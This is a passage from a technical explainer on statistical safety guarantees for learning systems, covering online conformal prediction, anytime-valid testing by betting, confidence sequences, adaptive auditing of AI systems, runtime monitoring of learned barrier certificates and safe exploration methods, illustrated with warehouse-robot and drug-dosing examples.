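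The same argument gives a tighter limit on excess misses, the dangerous kind of deviation. The level starts at 0.1 and cannot fall below −0.005, so the number of misses never exceeds αT by more than 0.105/0.005 = 21. There can therefore be at most 31 misses in the first 100 predictions and 121 in the first 1,000.

These misses can come in a row. In the worst case, the first 23 predictions all miss before the level drops below 0. A good record allows a longer run of misses, as it did with the regret bounds. After 1,800 consecutive hits the level reaches 1, and the next 223 predictions can all miss.

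### Meeting the guarantee without learning anything

A robot can achieve a 10% miss rate without looking at any data, by outputting the full set nine times and then the empty set once. It stops when the set is full, because the worker could be anywhere, and drives through the crossing when the set is empty, because the set contains no positions to avoid. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives a version that uses the widest set for the first 90% of the time and the narrowest for the last 10%. Over 1,000 crossings, that robot would stop at the first 900 and ignore the workers at the last 100.

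Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024), in *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, prove that the bound of Gibbs and Candès holds for any predictor that outputs the full set when the level is 0 or less and the empty set when it is 1 or more. The proof that the level stays in range uses only these two rules, so the sets can be completely random when the level is between 0 and 1.

A very large step size tightens the bound but makes the predictor much less informative, which shows how little the bound depends on learning. With γ = 10, the bound is 1.09/T, which is about 0.011 after 100 predictions instead of 1.81. Each hit then raises the level by 1 and each miss lowers it by 9. If the level starts at 0.1, only one prediction in every ten uses the data. If that prediction is a hit, the method outputs an empty set and then eight full ones. If it is a miss, the method outputs nine full sets.

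Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström argue that prediction sets should at least be nested, meaning that raising the confidence level never shrinks the set. Otherwise a medical program might list "healthy" as a possible diagnosis at 70% confidence and rule it out at 90%. But nesting doesn't exclude trivial solutions. A predictor can draw one random number between 0 and 1, then output the full set at every confidence level above that number and the empty set at every other level. These sets are nested and have the right miss rate, but they give no information about the outcome.

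The Gibbs and Candès bound is stronger in form than most safety theorems because it holds for every $T$ at once, with probability 1, on any data. But it limits only the average miss rate over many predictions, so the chance of a miss at the next crossing can still be anything from 0 to 1. A finite-sample guarantee can therefore fail to protect a single decision because it bounds the wrong quantity, even when $T$ is large enough for the bound to be tight.

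Gibbs and Candès's method does better in practice than the trivial solutions. They tested it on stock-market volatility and on county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election. Its hit rate over moving windows of 500 trading days or 300 counties stayed close to 90%, varying about as much as independent coin flips would. A method with a fixed level fell far short at times, for example on Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis. These hit rates are still averages, though over much shorter windows.

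Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that a bound on the average gives no information about a single time step. To get some, they assume that a hidden Markov chain generates the data and that the process has settled into a steady state. Let $d$ be the average change per step in the level that would give exactly the right miss rate. If the miss probability changes no faster than the level, the mean squared gap between the miss probability and α is at most

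$$\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}\,d + \frac{\gamma}{2}.$$

With γ = 0.005 and no drift, this allows a typical (root-mean-square) gap of 0.05, or half the target miss rate. A drift of 0.0001 per step raises the allowed gap to 0.15.

### Judging each prediction

One way to exclude trivial solutions is to require the right hit rate separately for each kind of set. A predictor that mixes full and empty sets then fails, as *Online Multivalid Learning* (2021) points out, because its hit rate is 100% on the full sets and zero on the empty ones. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that achieves this on arbitrary data, both for each threshold it uses and for groups that the designer specifies, which could include busy aisles. The guarantee is still an average, but it is taken over predictions that are more alike.

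Measuring regret on a standard loss for prediction sets also exposes the trivial solutions, but a predictor with low regret can still have the wrong miss rate. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, discuss an example in which the model's error is constant and the predictor allows for that error plus $1/\sqrt{t}$. Its regret is sublinear, but it never misses, so its miss rate stays at zero instead of approaching the target α.

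Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, propose to measure the gap at each time and only then add up:

$$\text{regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E\,\bigl|P(\text{hit at } t \mid \text{past}) - (1-\alpha)\bigr|.$$

The past includes any random choices by the predictor, so a full set has a gap of 0.1 and an empty set has a gap of 0.9. A predictor that outputs full sets 90% of the time and empty sets 10% of the time has an average gap of 0.18, and a regret of 1,800 after 10,000 predictions. Its long-run hit rate still matches the target exactly because gaps in opposite directions cancel, as safe and unsafe episodes do in the weak count of violations.

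Their algorithm sets its threshold from recent data and recalibrates at intervals that triple in length. It restarts if the hit rate over a recent stretch is too far from the target. If the data are independent and their distribution changes abruptly $N$ times, the regret is of order $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$. For gradual drift, it is of order $\sqrt{T} + V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where $V$ is the total drift. Liang and colleagues prove that no algorithm of the same type can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

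Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average gap after 10,000 predictions is 0.01 with no changes, 0.03 with 9 changes and 0.1 with 99. A robot that always outputs the full set also has an average gap of 0.1. The theorem's constants are much less favourable. With α = 0.1, the theorem's threshold for detecting drift is so high that the algorithm can't restart before roughly the 17,000th prediction, even if every prediction misses. Until then, it adapts only through its scheduled recalibrations.

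The new measure stops gaps from cancelling, but the theorem still bounds only their sum. A regret of 100 over 10,000 predictions could come entirely from 111 predictions that are almost certain to miss. The theorem also assumes independent data, and this assumption fails if a robot's driving changes where people walk.

### What does it cost to enforce the average?

Nobody knows in advance whether the data will be well behaved, so Gui and colleagues look for an algorithm that does well in both cases. On every data sequence, the miss rate after $T$ predictions must be within $\kappa T^{-\beta}$ of α, for every $T$. A larger β makes the requirement stricter. If the data are independent and identically distributed, the algorithm should also agree as often as possible with an oracle, a predictor built from the true distribution that has a hit probability of exactly 1 − α every time. They measure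 disagreement by the expected number of predictions on which one hits and the other misses.

They prove that the lowest achievable cost is of order

$$T^{\max\{1/2,\,\beta\}}.$$

The phase transition is at β = 1/2. Below this value, the long-run requirement doesn't increase the $\sqrt{T}$ rate that comes from learning the distribution, but above it the requirement determines the rate.

Even the oracle's misses fluctuate by chance. With α = 0.1, the standard deviation of their number after 10,000 predictions is 30. For κ = 1, the requirement allows a deviation of 631 misses if β = 0.3, which the oracle almost never exceeds, but only 16 if β = 0.7. To stay within 16, an algorithm has to keep departing from the oracle's correct sets. The method of Gibbs and Candès with a constant step size is the extreme case, β = 1, where it departs from them in a fixed share of all predictions.

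A simple algorithm achieves the optimal rate. It uses ordinary conformal prediction unless the next outcome could break the requirement. It outputs the full set if a miss would make the miss rate too high, and the empty set, which always misses, if a hit would make the miss rate too low.

Deliberate misses make little sense for a robot near people, and a designer can avoid them by setting only an upper limit on the miss rate. Gui and colleagues find that in a version with separate upper and lower limits, the looser of the two determines the rate, so a strict upper limit with a loose lower one gives a rate of only $\sqrt{T}$.

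*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) studies a strict limit of this kind, under which the number of misses may not exceed αt, rounded down, at any time $t$. With α = 0.1, this allows no misses in the first nine rounds, so the first nine sets must be full. The paper measures the excess size of the sets relative to the best predictor without the limit. Under some regularity conditions, the lowest expected excess by a known final time $T$ grows only like $\log T$. It grows like $T^{1/3}$ if the expected excess must be low at every time up to $T$, and like $\sqrt{T}$ if the excess is measured at the worst time, chosen in hindsight.

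This is a small drawback, given that the limit holds on every run from the first prediction. But the limit covers only the total, so the robot that stops at 900 crossings and then ignores the workers at the next 100 satisfies it at every step.

### The case for long-run coverage

The main defence of long-run coverage is that it needs no assumption about how the data arise, whereas a guarantee for each prediction does. If an adversary can see the prediction set before choosing the outcome, it can choose any outcome the set leaves out, so only the set of all possible outcomes is certain to contain the true one. Principato and Stoltz cite a 2026 result by Srinivas that rules out any non-trivial guarantee on the size of the sets against adversarial data. Learning agents often face data that depend on how people react to them, and a long-run guarantee still holds for such data.

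Sometimes the total number of errors is what matters. Liu describes a factory that inspects parts for faults and needs resources to correct each case where its list of possible faults omits the actual one. If the budget grows by one correction for every ten parts, a limit on the running number of omissions keeps the factory within budget, regardless of which parts are affected.

The guarantee assumes that the predictor learns the true outcome every time, as Gibbs and Candès note. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a harder problem in which the learner sees the outcome only when it declines to predict, so it must also limit how often it declines. A catastrophe removes the feedback altogether. Gibbs and Candès's method widens later prediction sets after a miss, which doesn't help if the miss destroys the robot or kills the worker.

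## Which statistical tools give a bound from finite, adaptively collected data?

A warehouse owner deciding whether to open a short cut needs more than a long-run average over many predictions. The owner needs an upper bound on that short cut's collision rate, computed from the trips so far. The usual large-sample interval takes the observed rate $\hat p$ after $n$ trips and goes 1.96 standard errors either way:

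$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

After 300 trips without a collision, $\hat p$ and its standard error are both zero, so the interval is a single point at zero. Yet a short cut with a collision rate of one in 200 has a 22% chance of producing 300 trips without a collision. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many observations is roughly normally distributed. This approximation is poor when the count of harms is zero or one.

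### Bounds for a fixed number of trips

The exact binomial bound avoids the approximation. It is the largest collision rate at which a record this good would still have probability δ. With no collisions in $n$ trips, that rate solves $(1-p)^n = \delta$, so the bound is

$$1 - \delta^{1/n}.$$

With no collisions in 300 trips and δ = 0.05, the exact upper bound on the collision rate is 0.99%. With one collision, it is 1.6%, whereas the normal interval ends just below 1%. The exact bound assumes that the trips are independent and have the same collision rate.

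Hoeffding's inequality assumes less. The observations must be independent and lie in a known range, say 0 to 1, but their distributions can differ, and they can measure the amount of damage instead of counting collisions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average exceeds the observed one by at most

$$\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}.$$

For 300 clean trips, this gives an upper bound of 7.1%, seven times the exact bound. The inequality uses only the range of the outcomes, so it allows for as much variation as a coin flip, far more than rare harm has. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 15,000 clean trips.

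Both bounds also assume that somebody fixed $n$ before the first trip.

### Checking until the answer is right

Suppose the owner wants to certify that the collision rate is below 1%, which takes 299 clean trips at the 95% level, and restarts the count after every collision. If the true rate is 2%, the robot will still eventually make 299 clean trips in a row with probability 1, and the owner will get a false certificate. On average this takes about 21,000 trips, or two weeks at a trip a minute, and involves about 420 collisions.

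Ordinary significance tests fail in the same way. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm at any one sample size chosen in advance. With normal data and equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five checks and 19% after ten. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain that for typical tests this chance reaches 100% if the checking never stops, a problem statisticians call "sampling to a foregone conclusion". This happens because the largest deviations of a running total from its expected value, measured in standard errors, grow like $\sqrt{2\log\log t}$, where $t$ is the sample size. This growth is extremely slow, but the deviations eventually pass any fixed threshold.

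People often act in good faith when they check their results before deciding whether to collect more data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known psychology experiment on "power posing", whose lead author later disavowed the result. Her team had tested about 25 subjects, looked at the results, then added 10, 7 and 5 more. At the time, this had seemed like a way to save money. In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the results.

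### When earlier results decide what comes next

A learning agent also chooses which data it collects, and this can bias its estimates. Suppose a robot stops using a shortcut after its first collision there, and estimates the shortcut's collision rate as one divided by the number of trips it took. If the true rate is 10% per trip, this estimate averages 25.6%. Shortcuts with an early collision get estimates that are far too high, and the robot never returns to collect the data that would correct them.

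Selection can also make a risk look smaller than it is. Suppose a warehouse has 100 shortcuts, each with a 1% chance of collision per trip, and a robot makes 300 trips through each. About five shortcuts will have no collisions. An owner who opens only those five would wrongly conclude that all five have collision rates below 1%.

One remedy is to divide the failure probability among the checks using Boole's inequality. If the owner allows an error probability of $\delta/(t(t+1))$ at trip $t$, these probabilities add up to $\delta$ over an infinite run, so the exact bound can be recomputed after every trip. But the bound is then 4.7% after 300 clean trips, and getting it below 1% takes almost 1,800. The sum counts each check as a separate chance of error, although the records after trips 299 and 300 are nearly the same.

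### Testing by betting

A better method treats the test as a gamble against the hypothesis. A gambler starts with wealth $M_0 = 1$ and, before each trip, bets some of it on the outcome, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis were true. The gambler can't borrow, so wealth never falls below zero. Under the hypothesis,

$$E[M_t \mid \text{past}] \le M_{t-1}.$$

A process with this property is called a supermartingale. The condition involves only the next outcome given everything so far, so it doesn't matter how the past influenced the route, the bet size or the decision to continue.

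Ville's inequality, which kept the true theory on the guardrail's list, limits the gambler's luck:

$$P(\exists\, t:\; M_t \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

To prove this, let α be 0.05 and suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20. The game is unfavourable under any strategy, including this one, so expected wealth at any later time is still at most 1. If the gambler has reached 20 by then with probability $q$, expected wealth is at least $20q$, so $q$ is at most 1/20. Since this holds for any time limit, the probability of ever reaching 20 is also at most 1/20.

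An e-process is a slightly more general measure of evidence whose expected value under the hypothesis is at most 1, no matter when data collection stops. Researchers need this generality when a hypothesis covers many distributions and no single game is unfavourable under all of them. Ramdas and colleagues describe an e-process as the minimum wealth across many simultaneous games, one against each distribution.

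### Certifying a low harm rate

To certify that a collision rate is below 1%, the gambler bets against the hypothesis that it is 1% or more. The boldest bet is to stake everything on "no collision". Each clean trip then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1/0.99, and a collision reduces it to zero. At a rate of exactly 1%, the expected factor is 0.99 × (1/0.99) + 0.01 × 0 = 1, and at higher rates it is less. Since $0.99^{-299}$ is just over 20, the gambler reaches the threshold of 20 after 299 clean trips. The binomial bound requires the same number of trips, but with the betting method the owner can watch the record the whole time.

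If the chance of a collision changes from trip to trip, a record with no collisions bounds only the average chance over the trips already made. If an owner certifies a short cut during a quiet month, that record doesn't bound the chance of a collision in a busier month such as December.

With the bold bet, a single collision leaves the gambler with nothing, and no later evidence can restore the wealth. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it.

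A more careful gambler bets as if the true rate were 0.1%. Wealth then grows by a factor of 0.999/0.99 after each clean trip and falls to a tenth of its value after a collision. Certification takes 332 clean trips instead of 299. With one collision, it is still possible but takes 587 trips in total.

Starting a new game with fresh money after each collision is equivalent to restarting the count, and it voids the guarantee. An owner who wants a second attempt has to split the original stake between the two. If each attempt gets half, the wealth in one of them has to grow 40-fold, which takes 368 clean trips with the bold bet.

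### Confidence sequences

Running one such game against every possible collision rate at once gives a confidence sequence. At each time, it contains the rates whose games haven't yet reached $1/\alpha$. The true rate $p$ is one of the candidates, and its game ever reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most α, so

$$P(\forall\, t:\; p \in C_t) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

As in the whole-run safety guarantee of Koller and colleagues, "for every $t$" is inside the probability.

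The gambler doesn't know which rate to bet on, and can spread the initial stake evenly over all of them. After $k$ collisions in $t$ trips, wealth in the game against rate $p$ is then

$$M_t(p) = \frac{1}{(t+1)\binom{t}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{t-k}}.$$

After 300 clean trips, this rules out every rate above 2.9%. If there was one collision among them, the limit is 3.6%.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give an explicit formula for data whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The average after $t$ observations is within

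$$1.7\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(2t) + 0.72\log(10.4/\alpha)}{t}}$$

of the true mean at all times at once. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the margin is half as large. Like Hoeffding's inequality, the formula makes no use of the fact that harm is rare, and the difference is large for a short record.

| Method | Upper bound after 300 clean trips | Valid if the owner checks after every trip? |
|---|---|---|
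| Normal interval | 0% | No |
| Exact binomial | 0.99% | No |
| Hoeffding | 7.1% | No |
| Exact binomial with Boole's inequality | 4.7% | Yes |
| Stake spread over all rates | 2.9% | Yes |
| Formula of Howard and colleagues | 11.7% | Yes |

Howard and colleagues recommend their formula only when simplicity matters, and compute tighter bounds numerically. One of these bounds is at most twice as wide as the ordinary normal interval across sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude. Their method doesn't require the observations to be independent or have a constant mean. If the mean changes, the confidence sequence estimates the running average of the observations' expected values, each conditional on the past.

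Continuous checking can also reduce the amount of data needed. Ramdas and Wang compare two tests of whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, each with error rates of at most about 5%. The best test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses. Wald's sequential test, which stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 or falls to 0.05, needed on average about 138 tosses in simulations with a fair coin and 139 with a biased coin.

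Some confidence sequences are only asymptotic, meaning that they are approximations that improve as data accumulate. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) introduces them for problems such as estimating causal effects from observational data, where finite-sample bounds are typically impossible. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes them from delayed-start sequences, which have a finite-sample guarantee after a burn-in of stated length. An operator who reads that a monitor is valid at all times therefore needs to know at which observation the guarantee starts.

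### Raising an alarm

After opening the short cut, the owner can reverse the game to get an alarm if the collision rate exceeds 1%. The gambler now bets against the claim that the rate is at most 1%, choosing bets as if the rate were 5%. The evidence is then a likelihood ratio, as in the test that Castellano and colleagues use to discard unsafe options. Each collision multiplies the evidence by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each clean trip multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the rate is 1% or less, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the robot runs.

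One collision can't trigger this alarm, because 5 is less than 20. Two collisions can if they come within the first seven trips, and three can if they come within the first 47.

With the choice of 5%, the evidence tends to grow only if the true rate is above about 2.5%. At a true rate of 2%, it tends to shrink, and the alarm may never sound even though the rate is twice the limit. A gambler who spreads the stake over several rates, or re-estimates the rate from earlier trips before each bet, can detect smaller excesses without weakening the limit on false alarms.

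### Auditing with a few chosen cases

People who test AI systems often write only 10 to 50 cases, choosing each one based on earlier failures. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a test can refute the claim that a system has no failure mode, defined as a group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs and has an average score below a threshold $q$. The test can't estimate average performance, because the auditor seeks out hard cases.

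The auditor picks a group, draws a case from it and scores the answer. With $q$ = 0.85 and a bet that the group's accuracy is 0.70, a wrong answer doubles the evidence and a right one multiplies it by 0.82. Five wrong answers in a row are enough to reach 20. In a stronger version, the auditor estimates the accuracy from past cases and spreads the stake over possible starting times, because finding a weak group may take a while.

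In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 graduate-level science questions to simulate a system that was weak in chemistry. The adaptive auditor, which could test up to 250 cases and could not see the subject labels, found the weakness much more often than auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance. An auditor told where the weakness was could need as few as 15 to 25 cases.

They also audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category, and 11 of the 28 categories fell below the 83% threshold. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the version with the stronger bets detected failure most often.

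Passing an audit is much weaker evidence than failing one. Zhou and colleagues pass a system if they can reject a second hypothesis, that every group the auditor picks from case $m$ onwards is failing. But rejecting it shows only that at least one of those groups was good enough. Poor auditors therefore often passed flawed systems, and the paper warns against treating a pass as evidence of robustness.

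If the auditor is sure to home in on a failure mode whenever one exists, a pass implies that there is none, but Zhou and colleagues prove this only in the limit as $m$ grows. By contrast, the probability of a false verdict on either hypothesis has a finite-sample bound.

### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

A monitor on a working robot has to learn from events that may be dangerous, whereas wrong answers in an audit do no damage because nobody acts on them. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) test such a monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*.

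A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the robot's state that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is then at most $B(x_0)$, its value at the start. If $B(x_0)$ is 0.05, the robot stays safe forever with probability at least 95%. But engineers often train $B$ as a neural network, which may fail to meet these requirements from the start or stop meeting them when conditions change.

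The monitor bets that $B$ will rise. Before each step, it sets a stake $\lambda$ based on recent changes in $B$. If $B$ then changes by $d$, the monitor multiplies the evidence by $1 + \lambda d$. The stake is at most $1/B$, so the evidence can't become negative. The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$.

A simpler monitor tracks the ratio $B(x_t)/B(x_0)$. It has the same false-alarm guarantee but may be too slow to be useful. For example, when $B(x_0)$ and α are both 0.05, the alarm sounds when $B$ reaches 1. If $B$ is below 1 throughout the safe region, the robot has already left the region by then.

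Cao and colleagues ran each monitor 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states, with α = 0.05 and 400 steps per run. On two systems with valid certificates, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9% for the adaptive monitor and 4.8% for the simple one. On two systems with invalid certificates, the adaptive monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5% for about 80% of starting states, while the simple monitor's exceeded 5% for 18% and 24% of them.

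They then added a protective stop to a simulated robot arm, whose neural network turned camera images and written instructions into movements. They introduced six faults, such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and counted how many of 180 faulty runs left a safe box. They set α to 0.1, and each run lasted up to 300 steps, or 15 seconds.

| Alarm threshold | Guaranteed limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the box |
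|---|---|---|
| No protective stop | – | 83 |
| Constant, at 10 | 10% | 40 |
| Starts at about 4 and rises to 10 | 27% | 19 |
| Starts at about 550 and falls to 10 | 10% | 65 |

The best result, 19 runs, comes from a threshold that does not guarantee the 10% limit. None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm at any threshold, but 30 runs are too few to show that the lower threshold is harmless. Cao and colleagues prove that a threshold keeps the limit for every possible evidence process only if it never drops below $1/\alpha$, so lowering it further to get earlier alarms loses that guarantee.

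The alarm also concerns the certificate, which is only indirectly connected to harm. In one system with an invalid certificate, 47% of runs raised an alarm but none became unsafe. A robot can also drift out of the safe region without raising an alarm if $B$ behaves as the certificate allows.

The guarantee covers only one run at a time, because the monitor restarts with each run. To limit false alarms over a series of runs, Cao and colleagues suggest shrinking α, for example by halving it each run. With a total α of 5%, the threshold would be about 21 million by the twentieth run.

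### Harm before the alarm

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not the detection delay, which is how long a true alarm takes. The harm done before the alarm depends on this delay. In some runs, the robot arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence to stop it.

If the warehouse robot's collision rate is 5% from the first trip, the logarithm of the evidence rises by an average of 0.041 per trip, and the alarm sounds when it reaches log 20, or about 3.0. Allowing for overshoot on the last collision, the average delay before the alarm is between 73 and 112 trips, during which the robot has an average of between 3.6 and 5.6 collisions.

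A good record makes the delay longer. After 1,000 clean trips, the evidence has shrunk by a factor of about $10^{18}$. If the short cut then becomes dangerous, the alarm takes about 1,070 further trips and 54 collisions. Zhou and colleagues shorten the delay by spreading the stake over possible starting times. If the share reserved for a bet starting at trip $j$ is $1/(j(j+1))$, the bet that starts when the short cut becomes dangerous needs about 400 trips and 20 collisions to raise the alarm.

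The owner can shorten the delay by monitoring something more frequent than harm. Suppose one close call in five ends in a collision, so that collision rates of 1% and 5% correspond to close-call rates of 5% and 25%. On average, an alarm based on close calls sounds after 13 to 21 trips and at most about one collision. But this approach requires harm to have a visible precursor, and some faults have none. If the first sign of danger is a fatal collision, the alarm can only sound afterward.

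## Can an agent learn without an unsafe opening phase?

To prevent its first collision, an agent needs some knowledge of its environment before it acts. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify any policy as safe without such knowledge.

Methods that protect from the first step mostly follow one pattern. The agent starts with behavior already known to be safe. It takes any other action only if the worst harm consistent with its data and assumptions is tolerable. As new data rule out some of the bad cases, the agent can take more actions. As with the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, the burn-in reduces performance instead of causing harm.

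### Widening a safe range

Suppose a program sets the dose of a drug and measures a safety margin after each dose, such as the patient's blood pressure minus the lowest safe value. A dose is unsafe if its margin is below zero. The designers know that the margin at dose 0 is at least 1.0 and that it falls by at most 2 for each extra unit of dose. The margin at dose $x$ is therefore at least $1.0 - 2x$, so the designers know that every dose up to 0.5 is safe before anyone has tried one.

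The program gives a dose of 0.5 and measures a margin of at least 0.8. At higher doses the margin is then at least $0.8 - 2(x - 0.5)$, which extends the safe range to 0.9. In general, if $\ell(x)$ is a lower bound on the margin at dose $x$ and $L$ is the maximum slope, the program can go up to

$$x + \frac{\ell(x)}{L}.$$

If the margin at 0.9 is at least 0.3, the range extends to 1.05. If the margin at 1.05 is at least 0.1, the range extends to 1.10. The steps get shorter as the margin shrinks, so the program approaches the dangerous dose without reaching it.

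Real measurements are noisy, so "at least 0.8" has to be a lower confidence bound that is valid at all doses and times at once. For example, an average reading of 0.9 with an error bar of 0.1 gives a lower bound of 0.8. Halving the error bar by repeating the dose takes about four times as many readings and extends the range only from 0.9 to 0.925.

SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies this rule with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function with error bars. The error bars are narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. SafeOpt tries the dose with the widest error bar among the certified doses that could be the best or could extend the range. A successor from 2018 extends the range as far as it can before looking for the best dose.

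The program can harm the patient if the true slope is as steep as 4. If the margin falls at that rate from the start, it reaches zero at a dose of 0.25 and is −1.0 at 0.5, so the program's first dose is harmful. The steep stretch could also come later. If the margin is 0.8 at a dose of 0.5 and falls by 4 per unit from there, it is −0.8 at a dose of 0.9. Both measurements before that harmful dose are consistent with the assumed slope of 2, so the program can't detect the error from its data in time.

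Smaller steps would reveal both problems. A first dose of 0.1, for example, would cause a fall of 0.4, where the assumption allows only 0.2. But small steps don't help against a sudden drop narrower than the step. Assuming a slope of 4 from the start would have prevented the harm, but the first range would then end at 0.25, and each later step would be half as long for the same margin.

The method also can't reach safe settings that lie beyond unsafe ones. A motor might run safely at low and high speeds but shake itself apart at a resonance in between. Any speed beyond the resonance has a worst case at least as bad as the resonance, so the program never certifies it as safe.

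### Learning how a machine moves

A drone or a racing car can take a harmless action that leads to a state from which a crash is unavoidable, so checking each action separately isn't enough. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the pattern to whole plans. The agent doesn't know the dynamics, the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, so it keeps every dynamics model that fits its data. It may follow a plan only if, under all of these models, the plan respects the constraints and ends in a known safe region. As in the method of Koller and colleagues, the designer supplies a backup controller for that region.

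To learn, the agent looks for a permitted plan that, under *at least one* model, passes through a state where the dynamics are still very uncertain. If the machine follows the predicted path, the agent gets a measurement there; otherwise, it learns about the dynamics from the deviation. The agent must always have a safe way back but doesn't have to take it before planning again, so nobody has to reset the machine between trials.

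Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine satisfies its constraints at all times, and that exploration ends after a finite number of planning rounds. For plans of 20 steps, a noise level of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.1 on the dynamics, the number of rounds is at most about 2,100 times a factor that grows slowly with the amount of data. Halving the tolerance at least quadruples this bound. A version of the algorithm that explores only where it could improve its reward can stop earlier, with a policy close to the best one it could safely reach.

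The guarantee depends on a known bound, $B$, on the size and irregularity of the unknown dynamics. $B$ plays the same role as the maximum slope in the dose example. If $B$ is too low, the error bars are too narrow, the true dynamics may lie outside the set of models, and a plan that is safe under every model in the set can still end in a crash.

### Testing a policy on a sample of models

Checking a policy under every plausible model is usually infeasible. Vignola and colleagues instead draw a finite number of models at random and require the policy to be safe under all of them. As data arrive, they adjust any sampled model that falls outside the error bars. If at least one sampled model is close enough to the truth, a policy that is safe by a small margin under every sampled model is also safe in reality.

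To have such a model with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\bigl(1 - e^{-d(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta))}\bigr)}$$

samples. Here $d$ is the number of state variables, ζ is the required closeness, and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as ζ shrinks. With δ = 0.05, $B = 2$ and $\phi(\zeta) = 3$, this is about 440 samples for one state variable and 1.5 billion for four.

The required closeness can be extreme. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, the noise level is 0.1, and there are four state variables. Tightening the limit on an episode's total cost by no more than 1 requires ζ to be 0.000005. If the model's initial standard deviation is 1, the formula means that more than $10^{25}$ samples are needed.

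Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large, but report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. The evidence for safety with fewer samples comes from experiments. The algorithm stayed within its cost limit throughout training in five runs of each of two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks.

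The method was also tested on a real remote-controlled race car driving around a pile of tyres, with 60 control decisions a second. The car started with a policy trained on earlier recordings, then improved on that policy's reward while staying safe. The version that checked only the average estimate had higher collision costs. This is encouraging, but there were only three runs, and the car used a group of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process that the theorem requires.

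Where the theorem applies, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − 2δ that the *expected* cost is within the limit in every episode. The actual cost of an individual episode can still exceed the limit. The method also needs someone to return the machine to its starting position after each episode, whereas the method of Prajapat and colleagues does not.

### Falling back on a safe policy

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) starts from a baseline policy that clears the safety limit by a known margin, ξ. In the simplest version of the method, each episode is a single decision. The algorithm estimates a safety score for every policy, with an error bar. If the baseline's error bar is more than half of ξ, the algorithm runs the baseline. Otherwise it considers only policies whose score is still acceptable after subtracting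 the error bar, and picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

Li and colleagues' algorithm runs a random mixture of a safe policy and a new one, but Kitamura and colleagues use such a mixture only in their proof, to show that their algorithm always has a policy to choose.

Suppose the baseline clears the limit by 0.2 with an error bar of 0.05, while the best policy only just meets the limit and has an error bar of 0.45. The estimate can be too low by one error bar, and the algorithm subtracts another. In the worst case, the baseline therefore appears to be 0.1 above the limit and the best policy 0.9 below it. A policy that follows the baseline 90% of the time and the best policy 10% of the time comes out exactly at the limit:

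$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Once the error bar for the best policy has shrunk to 0.05, the mixture can be half and half. The algorithm doesn't compute this mixture, but it can choose it or something that looks better, so the proof can bound how much reward the algorithm loses by being cautious.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that the algorithm runs is safe, and the number of times it falls back on the baseline grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. For actions with two features, ξ = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and a constant factor set to 1, the bound is about 42,000 fallbacks in a million rounds. For 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 24,000, which is more than the number of rounds, so it allows the algorithm to run the baseline the whole time.

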